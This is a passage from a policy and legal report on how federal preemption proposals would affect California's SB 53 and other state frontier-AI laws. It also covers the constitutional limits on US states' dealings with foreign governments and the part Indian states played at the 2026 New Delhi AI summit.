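- They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the law does not require outside audits. It also provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The main federal proposals would have very different effects on SB 53.

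| Proposal | What would remain of SB 53 |
|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | CalCompute and perhaps the whistleblower rules; the state could not have enforced the rest for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | All of it, unless a court struck it down, but California could lose broadband money |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Probably few of the duties on developers, which are not generally applicable law |
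| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CalCompute and perhaps the whistleblower rules; the other duties could return after three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | CalCompute and probably the whistleblower rules, plus a role in enforcing the federal duties |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Unclear until the company rewrites the clause on state law |
| Floor preemption, November 2026 | Whatever protects people more than the federal law |

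Most of these answers are interpretations of texts that may change. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says only that the June draft "could" displace SB 53 and the frontier laws of New York and Illinois. In the FRONTIER Act, much depends on the word "new", because California could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not new. But the sponsors did not intend that result, since Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 among the laws the clause targets. Judges differ on how much weight to give a sponsor's summary, so a state that wanted certainty would try to get the word changed or defined.

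Californians would lose little of the protection SB 53 gives them if the FRONTIER Act replaced it. The federal bill uses the same computing threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it requires similar frameworks and reports. It adds audits, verifiers and federal power to suspend a model. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and enforce the federal duties.

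Federal preemption would mostly take away California's power to go further, which the state wants to use. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released a plan for mandatory safety standards (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). It recommends independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its successors. Newsom asked Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

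The July version of the FRONTIER Act would clearly block the testing requirement, which is a form of outside auditing. The shutdown power is a harder case because it does not fit neatly into any of the three areas closed to the states. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders, but that limit does not cover state officials. Companies would presumably argue that a state shutdown order obstructs the federal scheme, and the courts would again have to decide the question under conflict preemption.

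A federal floor would protect Newsom's plan but might not save SB 53. SB 53 is weaker than the federal bill overall because it doesn't require audits, though some of its individual duties, such as the 24-hour alert, might prove stricter. Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" as one of the questions still open. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own.

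### The argument for one national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere. If California makes the company change the model, people in Ohio get the changed version too, though they have no vote in California. The Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce partly because the states had obstructed one another's trade in the 1780s, and supporters of preemption think AI is the kind of national product that power was meant to cover.

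Supporters of federal preemption also worry about the cost of complying with different state laws. Each state can define "developer", "high-risk" or "incident" in its own way, and a company selling nationally has to follow all the definitions. Large companies can afford the lawyers, but a start-up may avoid some states or never launch. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, makes the industry's case for uniform rules in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

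National security may be the best argument for federal preemption. Federal agencies have intelligence about foreign threats and can test models against classified information, which a state emergency office normally cannot do. A state that shut down a model might also cut off the armed forces or hospitals in other states that use it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, adds that a unified approach helps keep the United States ahead of China.

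### The argument for state laws

Supporters of state regulation can first argue that states act faster than Congress. California had a frontier AI law in force within about a year of drafting it, while Congress was still producing drafts. By late September 2026, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The administration relied on promises from companies. That month, six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball described this approach as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

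The strongest objection to the 2025 moratorium was that, without a federal law, preemption would replace state rules with nothing. This objection is weaker against a bill such as the FRONTIER Act, which has substantial rules of its own, but critics still fear losing stronger state laws. In September a coalition organised around Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged senators to set a strong federal floor that states could add to, rather than trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards".

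State laws also let legislators experiment. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence of this, since its sponsors adopted much that California had tried first. Colorado also supports the argument, because it passed an ambitious law and later replaced it, and the mistake, if it was one, did not bind the other 49 states. A mistaken federal law with preemption would bind the whole country until Congress had the votes to repeal it.

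### How much the differences cost

The complaint about cost is stronger for some laws than others. Colorado's original act would have covered ordinary employers and lenders, many of which have no AI specialists. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can manage the paperwork. Differences between the state laws on frontier AI have also been manageable so far. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California's normally gives 15 days, so a company that reports within 72 hours usually satisfies both.

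State laws would seriously conflict if one state required what another forbids, or if a company could not comply with a state's rule in that state alone. The current frontier laws create neither problem. Newsom's proposed shutdown power could create the second, because a company cannot stop training a model only in California. His proposal is therefore a stronger argument for a national rule than SB 53 is.

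The strength of the security argument also depends on which power is at issue. The argument is persuasive for emergency orders and tests that use classified information. It gives little reason to stop a state from requiring a public safety plan or protecting whistleblowers, because a state can do both without an intelligence service.

The disagreement over whether federal rules should be a floor or a ceiling matters because uniformity is the main thing companies would gain from a federal law. A ceiling, meaning rules that states may not exceed, would give them that uniformity, but a floor would not, because each state could add different requirements to it.

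### Republican states against preemption

State opposition to federal preemption crosses party lines. The 17 Republican governors who opposed the 2025 moratorium included those of conservative states such as Alabama, Idaho and Wyoming. Spencer Cox of Utah, who signed the letter, said in February 2026 that he supported Trump's push for American AI but wanted states to keep the power to protect children (Nextgov/FCW's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026)). That month the White House opposed a Utah AI transparency bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had also attacked attempts at preemption in late 2025.

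Their reasons are partly about federalism, which Republicans have traditionally defended, and partly about local complaints. Cox and Greg Abbott of Texas have both acted against data centre development (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). House Republicans, by contrast, voted almost unanimously for the larger bill that contained the original moratorium. Governors have to deal with parents and power bills in their own states, so a national market for AI may seem less urgent to them.

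Fiefia was still arguing the point on 1 December, on a panel with Schruers and EPIC head Alan Butler (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The governors' principles of 22 November

Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced a bipartisan governors' group on AI around the beginning of October, after Congress had left Washington for the midterm elections without acting. The group became the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, part of the National Governors Association, which Moore chairs. He leads the council with two Republicans, Spencer Cox of Utah and Mike Braun of Indiana, and a fellow Democrat, Josh Stein of North Carolina.

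The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced the council's principles on 22 November. Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026) explains that the principles divide responsibility by type of risk. The federal government would deal with national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. The states would protect their residents and govern how people and organisations use AI in areas of state responsibility. The governors also want a say before Congress acts.

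The governors' other principles are easier to agree with. Governments should advance innovation while protecting the public, help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and match safeguards to credible evidence of risk. Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict one another, or favour large companies. The governors also called for independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents.

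This division concedes a good deal to the federal government. SB 53 governs the development of frontier models, so by the governors' own test it looks like a federal subject, as does most of Newsom's plan. The governors protected themselves by warning that they would judge any preemption against their association's existing principles of federalism, as Charles (2026) reported in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*. But an association of all the governors could hardly have defended California's wish to regulate for the whole country. The principles protect what most states do, such as setting rules on chatbots for children or on AI in their own agencies.

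The governors also leave international cooperation on AI to federal leadership. They asked to be consulted on domestic policy but did not ask to join international talks, where the Constitution limits what states may do in any case.

Charles, writing for the conservative site Townhall, emphasized the governors' admission that government does not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it. If that disqualifies governors, it also disqualifies Congress, so it supports neither side of the argument over preemption.

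### How states reach Congress

Governors, legislators and attorneys general influence federal law in different ways. Governors write to congressional leaders and work through their association. They can also act alone. In September 2026, the governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia issued executive orders on AI or took similar steps. State legislators pass the laws that Congress then has to deal with, and their national conference lobbies against preemption. Attorneys general sign joint letters, enforce state law and can sue the federal government if it withholds money. They have asked the federal government to stay out, but in September 23 states also called on Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

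None of these officials has a formal role in drafting a federal bill. State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, which gave them direct influence over Congress, but voters now elect senators. Committees may invite a governor to testify but may ignore the governor's advice. A 1999 executive order directs federal agencies to consult state officials before making rules that displace state law, but it does not bind Congress, and it only encourages independent agencies such as the FTC to comply. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that states should look mainly to politics, rather than the courts, to protect them from Congress.

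Westminster by convention seeks the Scottish Parliament's consent on devolved matters, while Congress does not need the consent of state legislatures. Yet US states have been more successful in practice. Their objections helped to defeat preemption twice in 2025, when the president's party controlled both chambers. Members of Congress depend on voters in their states, and many would rather not have to justify overriding a popular state law. This influence helps states more in blocking bills than in shaping them. The FRONTIER Act offers attorneys general a formal role, but in enforcing the law rather than drafting it.

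### The position in December 2026

SB 53 and the executive order both remain in force. The outgoing Congress has only a few weeks left, but Obernolte said on 22 November that it could still pass a bipartisan bill before the end of the year because major parts of the Great American AI Act package had gone through committee and were waiting for time on the House floor.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has promised to advance legislation on independent evaluation and developers' liability, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). Senate Democrats are still debating how to proceed, and one senator has proposed a select committee (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

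The change helps the states, but it does not guarantee them a federal law that sets only a minimum standard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Trump wants a light national standard, while Trahan's latest outline would let states exceed a fairly demanding one. If neither side gives way, there will be no federal statute and state laws will stay in force. California is unlikely to wait. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation based on the November plan.

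## US states dealing with foreign governments

US states have limited freedom to act abroad, so the governors' council conceded less than it might seem when it left international AI cooperation to federal leadership in November 2026. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and Congress or the courts can stop some of their other dealings. States have still signed hundreds of agreements with foreign governments, and California has one that mentions AI.

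### Treaties and compacts

The Treaty Clause in Article I, section 10 of the Constitution bars states from entering into any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", and Congress cannot waive the ban. The Compact Clause in the same section requires a state to get Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power.

The Constitution does not define these words, so the line between them comes from later cases. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a boundary dispute, the Supreme Court described treaties as agreements "of a political character", such as military alliances and transfers of sovereignty. It also read the Compact Clause narrowly, holding that a state needs Congress's consent only if an agreement would increase the state's political power in a way that might encroach on federal supremacy. Taken literally, the clause would require an act of Congress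 for even the most trivial arrangement between two states.

Two later cases supplied more detailed tests. In *Northeast Bancorp* (1985) the court listed the usual signs of a compact:

- The agreement takes effect only if each side acts in return for the other.
- It applies only to a particular region.
- It sets up a joint body with regulatory power.
- Neither side can change it or leave it alone.

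In *U.S. Steel* (1978), the court asked whether an agreement gave states powers they would otherwise lack, whether the states had handed sovereign power to an outside body, and whether they were free to withdraw.

Both cases concerned agreements among US states, and the Supreme Court has never explicitly applied these tests to an agreement with a foreign government. Most experts believe the tests do apply, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec*. If the court chose a stricter rule, hundreds of existing agreements could be open to challenge.

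### The rule against state foreign policy

The third limit is the foreign affairs doctrine, which judges infer from the Constitution's grant of foreign policy powers to the President and Congress. Courts can use it to invalidate a state law even when the state has made no agreement with anyone. Three Supreme Court cases define the doctrine.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon resident who died leaving heirs in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their country gave Americans similar rights and would not confiscate the heirs' property. The Supreme Court struck down the law as Oregon applied it, because state judges were using inheritance cases to assess communist governments and the honesty of their diplomats. The federal government had told the court that the law did not unduly interfere with its foreign relations. A state law can therefore be struck down under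 *Zschernig* without contradicting any federal policy, although the Supreme Court has not since struck one down on that ground alone.

*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that conflicted with federal policy. The law restricted state agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule. Three months after it took effect, Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the President discretion to adjust them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted the state law, which prevented the President from offering Burma access to the whole US economy in return for reform. Japan and the European Union had complained about the Massachusetts law at the World Trade Organization.

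*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law requiring insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The United States had agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a German fund and an international commission, which relied on insurers' voluntary cooperation. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law had to give way to the President's policy, although the agreement with Germany did not expressly displace state law.

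*Garamendi* is the most useful of the three cases to a president who wants to stop a state's dealings on AI. But five years later, in *Medellín*, the court described its earlier rulings on executive agreements as a narrow group about settling civil claims, so a presidential statement against state AI agreements would probably not be enough to stop them.

### The carbon market with Québec

The closest precedent for a state AI agreement is a lawsuit about carbon emissions. California caps total greenhouse gas emissions from certain businesses and issues tradable allowances up to that cap. Québec has a similar system. In 2013 the two governments agreed to link the two systems, so that from January 2014 a business in either place could use allowances from the other. Their joint auctions raised about $12 billion for California in six years. A 2017 agreement replaced the first and added Ontario.

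In 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. In October 2019 the federal government sued California. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California*, the complaint objected to states conducting "their own foreign policy to advance their own narrow interests". Fourteen states, led by Oregon, filed a brief supporting California.

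In March 2020, Judge William Shubb of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the treaty and compact claims in *United States of America v. State of California* (2020). Federal lawyers called California's agreement with Québec an "emissions treaty", relying on a 2007 Supreme Court remark that Massachusetts could not negotiate one with China or India. Shubb dismissed the remark as a "stray comment". In his view, the agreement fell far short of an alliance or a transfer of sovereignty because California and Québec each kept their own targets and regulations.

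The compact claim also failed, because Shubb found none of the four signs from *Northeast Bancorp*. The agreement did not require either government to pass laws, and governments anywhere could apply to join it. The non-profit company that ran the auctions had no regulatory power. The fourth sign, a restriction on leaving, was the most difficult for California because ending the agreement required every party's written consent. But the agreement recognised each government's right to repeal its own rules. California had amended its regulations more than five times without consulting Québec, and Ontario had pulled out in 2018 without giving notice. Federal lawyers argued that the money at stake made leaving unrealistic, but Shubb held that the test was legal freedom to leave.

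In July 2020, Judge Shubb of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered the claim under the foreign affairs doctrine, which he divided into two along the same lines as ordinary preemption. The conflict claim required a clear federal policy that California had contradicted. The President's wish to negotiate a better climate deal did not qualify, because a plan to negotiate is not yet a policy. California's carbon market was also consistent with the 1992 UN climate convention, which the United States had ratified.

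To establish field preemption, the federal government had to show that California had gone beyond a traditional state responsibility and intruded on federal power over foreign affairs. It won the first point because, although states have long regulated pollution, the California legislature had written into its climate law that it wanted to encourage other countries to act, and the state had helped create an international market.

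California won on the second point because the federal government had no evidence of harm. In *Crosby*, trading partners had complained formally, and federal officials had consistently testified that the Massachusetts law was complicating their diplomacy. In this case, federal lawyers could only suggest that other countries might prefer to deal with California. Shubb called that "a distinct possibility" but said there was no evidence it had happened or would happen. He also noted that US states and Canadian provinces already had more than 400 agreements with each other.

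The federal government might win a similar case with better evidence, for example that a foreign government had refused a federal request because a state had already given it what it wanted.

The Trump administration appealed in September 2020, and the Biden administration dropped the appeal the following April (Mindock, 2021, *Biden Admin. Drops Challenge To Calif.'s Cap-And-Trade Deal*). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit dismissed it by agreement, without ruling on the law (*United States of America v. State of California*, 2021). Shubb's reasoning therefore remains that of one trial judge, and other courts may follow it but do not have to.

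### How the tests would apply to AI

Suppose first that California and the UK's AI Security Institute signed a non-binding memorandum to share the results of safety tests. The memorandum should be constitutional because it is not a political alliance, it gives California no new power and either side could stop at any time. The main risk is in what the state shares. If the results revealed a way to attack US computer systems or build a weapon, federal secrecy or export rules might forbid the transfer and would override the memorandum. Federal officials could also show more easily than in the carbon case that the state was interfering with national security.

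A binding agreement to recognise a foreign regulator's audits would be much riskier. Suppose California required audits of frontier models, as Governor Newsom's November plan proposes, and promised to accept British audits as long as Britain accepted Californian ones. Each side's duty would then depend on the other's, which is one sign of a compact. If neither could leave without the other's consent, that would be another sign. California would also be letting a foreign body decide whether a company had met a Californian requirement, which begins to resemble handing over sovereign power.

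Such an agreement would probably not be a treaty in the constitutional sense, because it covers one narrow subject. But California would be wise to ask Congress for consent. Consent turns a compact between states into federal law, and if the same rule applied to foreign agreements, it would strengthen California's position. Without consent, the state could reserve the right to reject any audit and to withdraw at any time. Those terms would make the agreement much safer in court but less useful to companies that wanted certainty.

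The third example is a state law that accepts compliance with EU rules in place of compliance with the state's own. It involves no agreement, so neither the Treaty Clause nor the Compact Clause applies, and the state can repeal it at any time. California's SB 53 already allows something similar for federal rules on incident reports.

The foreign affairs doctrine could still apply, depending on how a state drafts its law. A law that accepted rules from "trustworthy" governments would make state officials judge foreign regimes, as Oregon's judges did in *Zschernig*. Naming particular EU requirements and explaining how they protect the state's residents would be safer. Under Shubb's reasoning, the Trump administration's dislike of EU technology rules does not displace state law, though a federal statute or trade agreement that rejected those rules might.

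A state can therefore get much of the practical benefit of mutual recognition by unilaterally recognising compliance with EU law, but it cannot oblige the EU to recognise compliance with the state's law.

### What states have done on AI abroad

The clearest example of a state dealing with a foreign government on AI is California's memorandum with Denmark, signed on 22 August 2025. Governor Newsom and Denmark's ambassador to the United States, Jesper Møller Sørensen, signed it in the presence of the Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, according to CalChamber Alert's *California, Denmark Agree to Cooperate on Climate, Technology Efforts* (2025).

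The preamble to California's memorandum with Denmark (State of California, 2025) mentions AI as a technology that both governments want to develop and expresses their wish for a "safe, secure, and trustworthy digital future". The memorandum's stated purpose is a "flexible framework" for cooperation, the sort of wording that keeps an agreement outside the Compact Clause. According to KQED's *California and Denmark Sign 'Comprehensive' Agreement on Climate and Tech* (2025), officials expected the work to focus largely on green energy, sustainability and AI, and Rasmussen called the memorandum Denmark's most comprehensive with any US state.

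The California Governor's Office (2025) said the state was "uniquely positioned to lead the international conversation" on emerging technology. A court might give this claim little weight. In the carbon case, Shubb refused to consider similar statements by California's governors, calling them "typical political hyperbole". But he did hold the legislature's wording against the state, so such a claim is legally riskier in a statute than in a press release.

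Foreign governments regularly sign memoranda with US states. The one California signed with the UK on 16 February 2026 was the UK's twelfth with a US state, after ones with states including Washington and Florida, according to AJ Bell's *UK's Miliband, California Governor Newsom sign clean energy agreement*. It covers clean energy, climate resilience and environmental protection. The UK government's *UK–California climate and energy agreement* (2026) does not list AI among the memorandum's priorities. Trump nevertheless called it "inappropriate" for Newsom to make such agreements and for the British to deal with him, according to E&E News' *Trump derides Newsom and calls his UK deal 'inappropriate'*. A foreign government that wants something from the White House may take that as a warning, however the courts would rule on such agreements.

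There is little evidence of other state activity on AI abroad. Governors often lead trade missions, and some probably now seek AI investment, but there is no well-documented state mission devoted to AI governance. Newsom's 2023 trip to China, when he met President Xi Jinping, was about climate and economic cooperation.

There is no well-documented case of a governor, state official or state legislator taking part in any of the four AI summits, though individual legislators could have attended side events in Paris or New Delhi without much public record. Newsom was in Europe signing the UK memorandum on the day the New Delhi summit opened.

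The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects national testing bodies, met in San Francisco in November 2024. *Diplomacy in Crisis, Subnational Diplomacy Evolves* (Jordan and Klaus, 2025) includes the meeting among the diplomatic events California has hosted. But the federal government convened it, and there is no sign that California's government had a role in the talks.

State leaders also face little public pressure to do more. In 2023 and 2024 surveys cited by Jordan and Klaus, about two-thirds of Californians answered "no" or "don't know" when asked whether they supported state and local engagement with foreign leaders. Among those who did support it, 47 per cent favoured work on climate and 21 per cent on trade. These answers are limited evidence about attitudes to AI in particular, but they suggest a governor would gain few votes by fighting for a place at a summit.

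### Influence abroad without diplomacy

California has influenced AI companies much more through SB 53 than through any memorandum. The law covers developers based on how much computing power they used in training, so training a model abroad does not exempt a company if California can enforce the law against it. Most leading US developers have their headquarters in the state, which makes enforcement easier.

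Once a large developer has to publish a safety framework for California, people everywhere can read it. A regulator in London or Seoul can compare the company's conduct with its promises without any agreement with California. The company also has a reason to follow the same internal procedures worldwide, because the same staff usually test a model for every market before its release.

Foreign governments can also influence US states. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that companies' frameworks must show alignment with national and international standards. Standards that other countries helped write can therefore affect how a company complies in California, although the state had no seat in the negotiations.

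CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, citing state bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. When more governments require the same document, each additional law adds less to a company's compliance costs. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance around the world.

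This influence is uneven because a company cannot easily keep a published framework or a change to the model itself within one state, but it can limit its compliance with other duties to California. For example, incident reports under SB 53 go to Californian officials, and a foreign regulator has no right to them. To share these reports routinely, California would need an arrangement with that regulator, which would raise the same constitutional questions.

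The foreign affairs doctrine also limits laws aimed mainly at events abroad. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has struck down Californian laws that opened the state's courts to claims over art looted in the Holocaust and insurance for victims of the Armenian genocide. SB 53 is much safer because the disasters it aims to prevent could happen in California. A state law that told developers which foreign governments they could sell to would be much more likely to be struck down, as Massachusetts's law on Burma was.

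State legislators can also put pressure on companies without passing a law. In 2026 Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which outside parties would verify. Wiener's office said the framework would not replace state, federal or international action. An agreement among the main developers could affect AI worldwide, but the legislators cannot force them to make one.

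### The State Department's sub-national unit

For a few years, states had a federal office to help them deal with foreign governments. Under President Obama, Reta Jo Lewis became the State Department's first special representative for subnational affairs, according to The Nation's *As Trump Tears Up Our Treaties, Can Local Efforts Yield Diplomatic Fruit?*. In October 2022 the Biden administration created a larger Subnational Diplomacy Unit to coordinate the department's work with governors, mayors and other local officials in the United States and abroad.

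The second Trump administration dismantled the unit. By December 2025, Jordan and Klaus called it the "former" unit and listed it among the federal offices that had been lost or were being taken apart.

The unit gave a governor's staff someone to ask whether a proposed memorandum would cause legal or diplomatic trouble, and it gave federal officials early notice of states' plans. Both would be useful for AI, where state officials may not know which test results are sensitive. The unit did not give states a vote in US foreign policy or a right to join national delegations. Without the unit, states get less supervision but also less help, and disputes are more likely to reach the federal government after a state has signed.

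Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, has tried to establish a similar office by law, which would make it harder for a president to abolish. In 2019 he sponsored the City and State Diplomacy Act, a bipartisan bill to create one, and he later reintroduced it. He proposed the office again in August 2025, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), and in June 2026, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Lieu, 2026). Under the 2026 amendment, the office would advise local officials as they negotiate memoranda with foreign governments and warn them about the risks of dealing with "countries of concern". It would be in Los Angeles. Its listed duties include helping to attract foreign investment and bidding for major international events, but not securing places for states in US delegations.

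## Indian states at the 2026 New Delhi summit

Indian states played a larger part in the February 2026 summit than sub-national governments are known to have played in any earlier one. Seven states co-hosted conferences beforehand, more than 15 exhibited at the summit, and several chief ministers, who head the state governments, gave speeches there. But no published record shows a chief minister or state minister speaking in the leaders' or ministers' sessions, and the New Delhi Declaration does not mention the states.

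### What the constitution gives New Delhi

The Indian constitution sorts subjects into three lists. Only the national Parliament may legislate on the Union List, which includes foreign affairs, treaties and participation in international conferences. The State List includes police, public health, hospitals and agriculture. Education is on a third list, where both Parliament and the states may legislate, though national law normally prevails. None of the lists mentions AI, and Parliament has power over anything they omit, the reverse of the rule in the United States and Scotland. Parliament could therefore regulate AI developers without relying on any treaty, while the states run most of the hospitals, schools and police forces that use AI products.

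Article 253 goes further by letting Parliament pass any law needed to implement a treaty or "any decision made at any international conference", even on a subject from the State List. The British statute of 1935 that preceded the constitution required a province's governor to consent to such laws on provincial subjects, but the constitution omitted that condition. An Indian state therefore has no equivalent of Québec's power to leave a treaty unimplemented.

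The wording about conferences matters for AI summits because it is not limited to binding agreements. Parliament cited the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm as a basis for its air pollution law of 1981 and its Environment Act of 1986, although the Stockholm declaration was not binding. A summit declaration could in principle support a national law on AI in state hospitals or police forces similarly. The New Delhi text would be a weak basis because it contains very few decisions. A firmer text from a later summit might be enough, and the states would have no formal role in agreeing to it.

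Parliament needs the approval of at least half the state legislatures to change the three lists, but it can redraw or abolish a state by ordinary law after asking that state's legislature for its views. In 2014 it created Telangana out of Andhra Pradesh, although the Andhra Pradesh legislature had voted against the plan.

### The seven regional conferences

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the national government held conferences with the governments of Meghalaya, Gujarat, Odisha, Madhya Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and Kerala through the IndiaAI Mission, its programme for AI computing, data and training. The first, in Meghalaya's capital, Shillong, drew more than 700 delegates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meghalaya’s first regional AI conference focuses on citizen empowerment* (2025). The subjects of Gujarat's sessions included farming, health, finance and translation between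 Indian languages, according to the national government's Press Information Bureau (2025). Rajasthan launched a state AI policy at its conference, and Uttar Pradesh announced a state-funded AI programme.

The Madhya Pradesh conference, held in Bhopal on 15 January, is the best documented. It covered AI in government and public services. Chief Minister Mohan Yadav promised policy support for AI in mining, health and other sectors. Officials from the national and state governments, companies and universities compared uses of AI in farming, education and training. Two speakers from the national side explained the IndiaAI Mission.

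The results were mostly agreements and launches, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Mission, MeitY & Government of Madhya Pradesh Conclude the Madhya Pradesh* (2026). The IndiaAI Mission agreed to support 30 data and AI labs in Madhya Pradesh, out of 570 planned nationally. The organisers also announced agreements with Google, the software industry body nasscom and others, and unveiled four online portals for citizens. Yadav launched a state policy on space technology.

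The press office's account includes no recommendations for the summit. Anurag Jain, the state's most senior civil servant, told the conference that Madhya Pradesh's AI priorities were "aligned with the Indian Government's priorities". This statement, which may well be true, gave national officials nothing new to take into the negotiations. The conference seems to have been better suited to promoting national policy in the state than to collecting the state's views.

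Kerala's programme included more policy. Before the conference, IndiaAI announced that the organisers planned to present the state's own Responsible AI Framework there. Chief Minister Pinarayi Vijayan told the conference that AI had to respect democratic values and called privacy and data protection critical concerns, according to NewsDrum's *AI can revolutionise governance if aligned with democratic values* (2026).

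### From the conferences to the declaration

Any influence the conferences had on the declaration most likely came through the summit's seven working groups, one for each heading in the final text. India chaired each group with foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*.

Uttar Pradesh came closest to this process. On 12 January, the state and national governments jointly convened a meeting of the working group on economic growth and social good in Lucknow, the state capital. The Indian co-chair came from NITI Aayog, the national government's policy think tank, and the other co-chairs were the Netherlands and Indonesia, according to IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group*. But the group met on the first day of Lucknow's two-day conference, too early to consider the conference's conclusions. In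 Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI, MeitY & Government of Uttar Pradesh Set to Host Regional AI* (2026), officials said they expected the results of both meetings to contribute to a national roadmap for the summit.

The declaration's text on this working group's subject takes note of a Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary scheme to help successful uses of AI spread "across regions". The states had shown many such uses at their conferences, so Indian negotiators may have had them in mind. But the working group's published aims include supporting exemplary uses, so the idea need not have come from a state. No public document traces any wording in the declaration to a regional conference.

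The national government said little about the link. On 8 February, about two weeks after the last conference, its Press Information Bureau published *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). This long account of the working groups does not mention the conferences, but it cites AI tools for farmers in Andhra Pradesh and Maharashtra, two states that had not hosted a conference. Kerala held its conference less than four weeks before the declaration, when diplomats had presumably already drafted much of the text.

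One state official held a senior position in the summit process. Rajesh Aggarwal, the Indian chair of the working group on inclusion, was chief secretary of Maharashtra, the state's top civil servant, according to AI Spectrum India's *India pushes inclusive AI ahead of Impact Summit 2026*. Switzerland and Nigeria led the group with India. But Aggarwal may have owed the role to his earlier career. He had spent more than a decade in the national government, most recently running its department for people with disabilities, and returned to Maharashtra only in October 2025, according to Indian Masterminds' *IAS Rajesh Aggarwal appointed new Maharashtra Chief Secretary* (2025). When the group met in Hyderabad, he spoke about India's digital systems, and there is no sign that he was representing Maharashtra.

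### Where the chief ministers spoke

Prime Minister Modi spoke for India in the leaders' plenary. The chief ministers appeared elsewhere in the programme.

- Chandrababu Naidu of Andhra Pradesh and Himanta Biswa Sarma of Assam were due to discuss India's economic growth. Deccan Chronicle's *AI needs to be democratic for all* (2026) called this a plenary session, but the other participants it listed were a national minister and representatives of the technology company TCS.
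- Devendra Fadnavis of Maharashtra gave the keynote in a session on farming, which also had a speaker from the World Bank (NeGD's *AI Must Be Built on Trusted Data, Ethical Governance and Public Accountability* (2026)).
- Revanth Reddy of Telangana gave a keynote on technology in government on 20 February.

State representatives could also attend the opening ceremony. Arunachal Pradesh sent officials, and Telangana's technology minister, Sridhar Babu, was due to go with Reddy as a "special invitee", according to Hyderabad News Hunt's *Sridhar Babu to speak at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The published accounts do not name everyone at the leaders' and ministers' sessions, so a chief minister may have attended one without speaking.

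Speaking slots were plentiful at the summit, which had more than 500 sessions and over 3,250 speakers, according to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. Still, the Indian government included state leaders without giving them a part in the negotiations. The UK had not given devolved ministers a similar role at Bletchley.

In his keynote, Reddy asked for the states to have a bigger role in national policy, but he did not ask for a seat among the foreign delegations. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote Address_Revanth Reddy_Chief Minister Telangana* (2026), he proposed AI ministries in both the national and state governments, a joint "war room" to follow developments in AI, and a national AI council modelled on the GST Council or NITI Aayog. He also wanted India to hold AI summits every six months, in cities such as Hyderabad, Telangana's capital.

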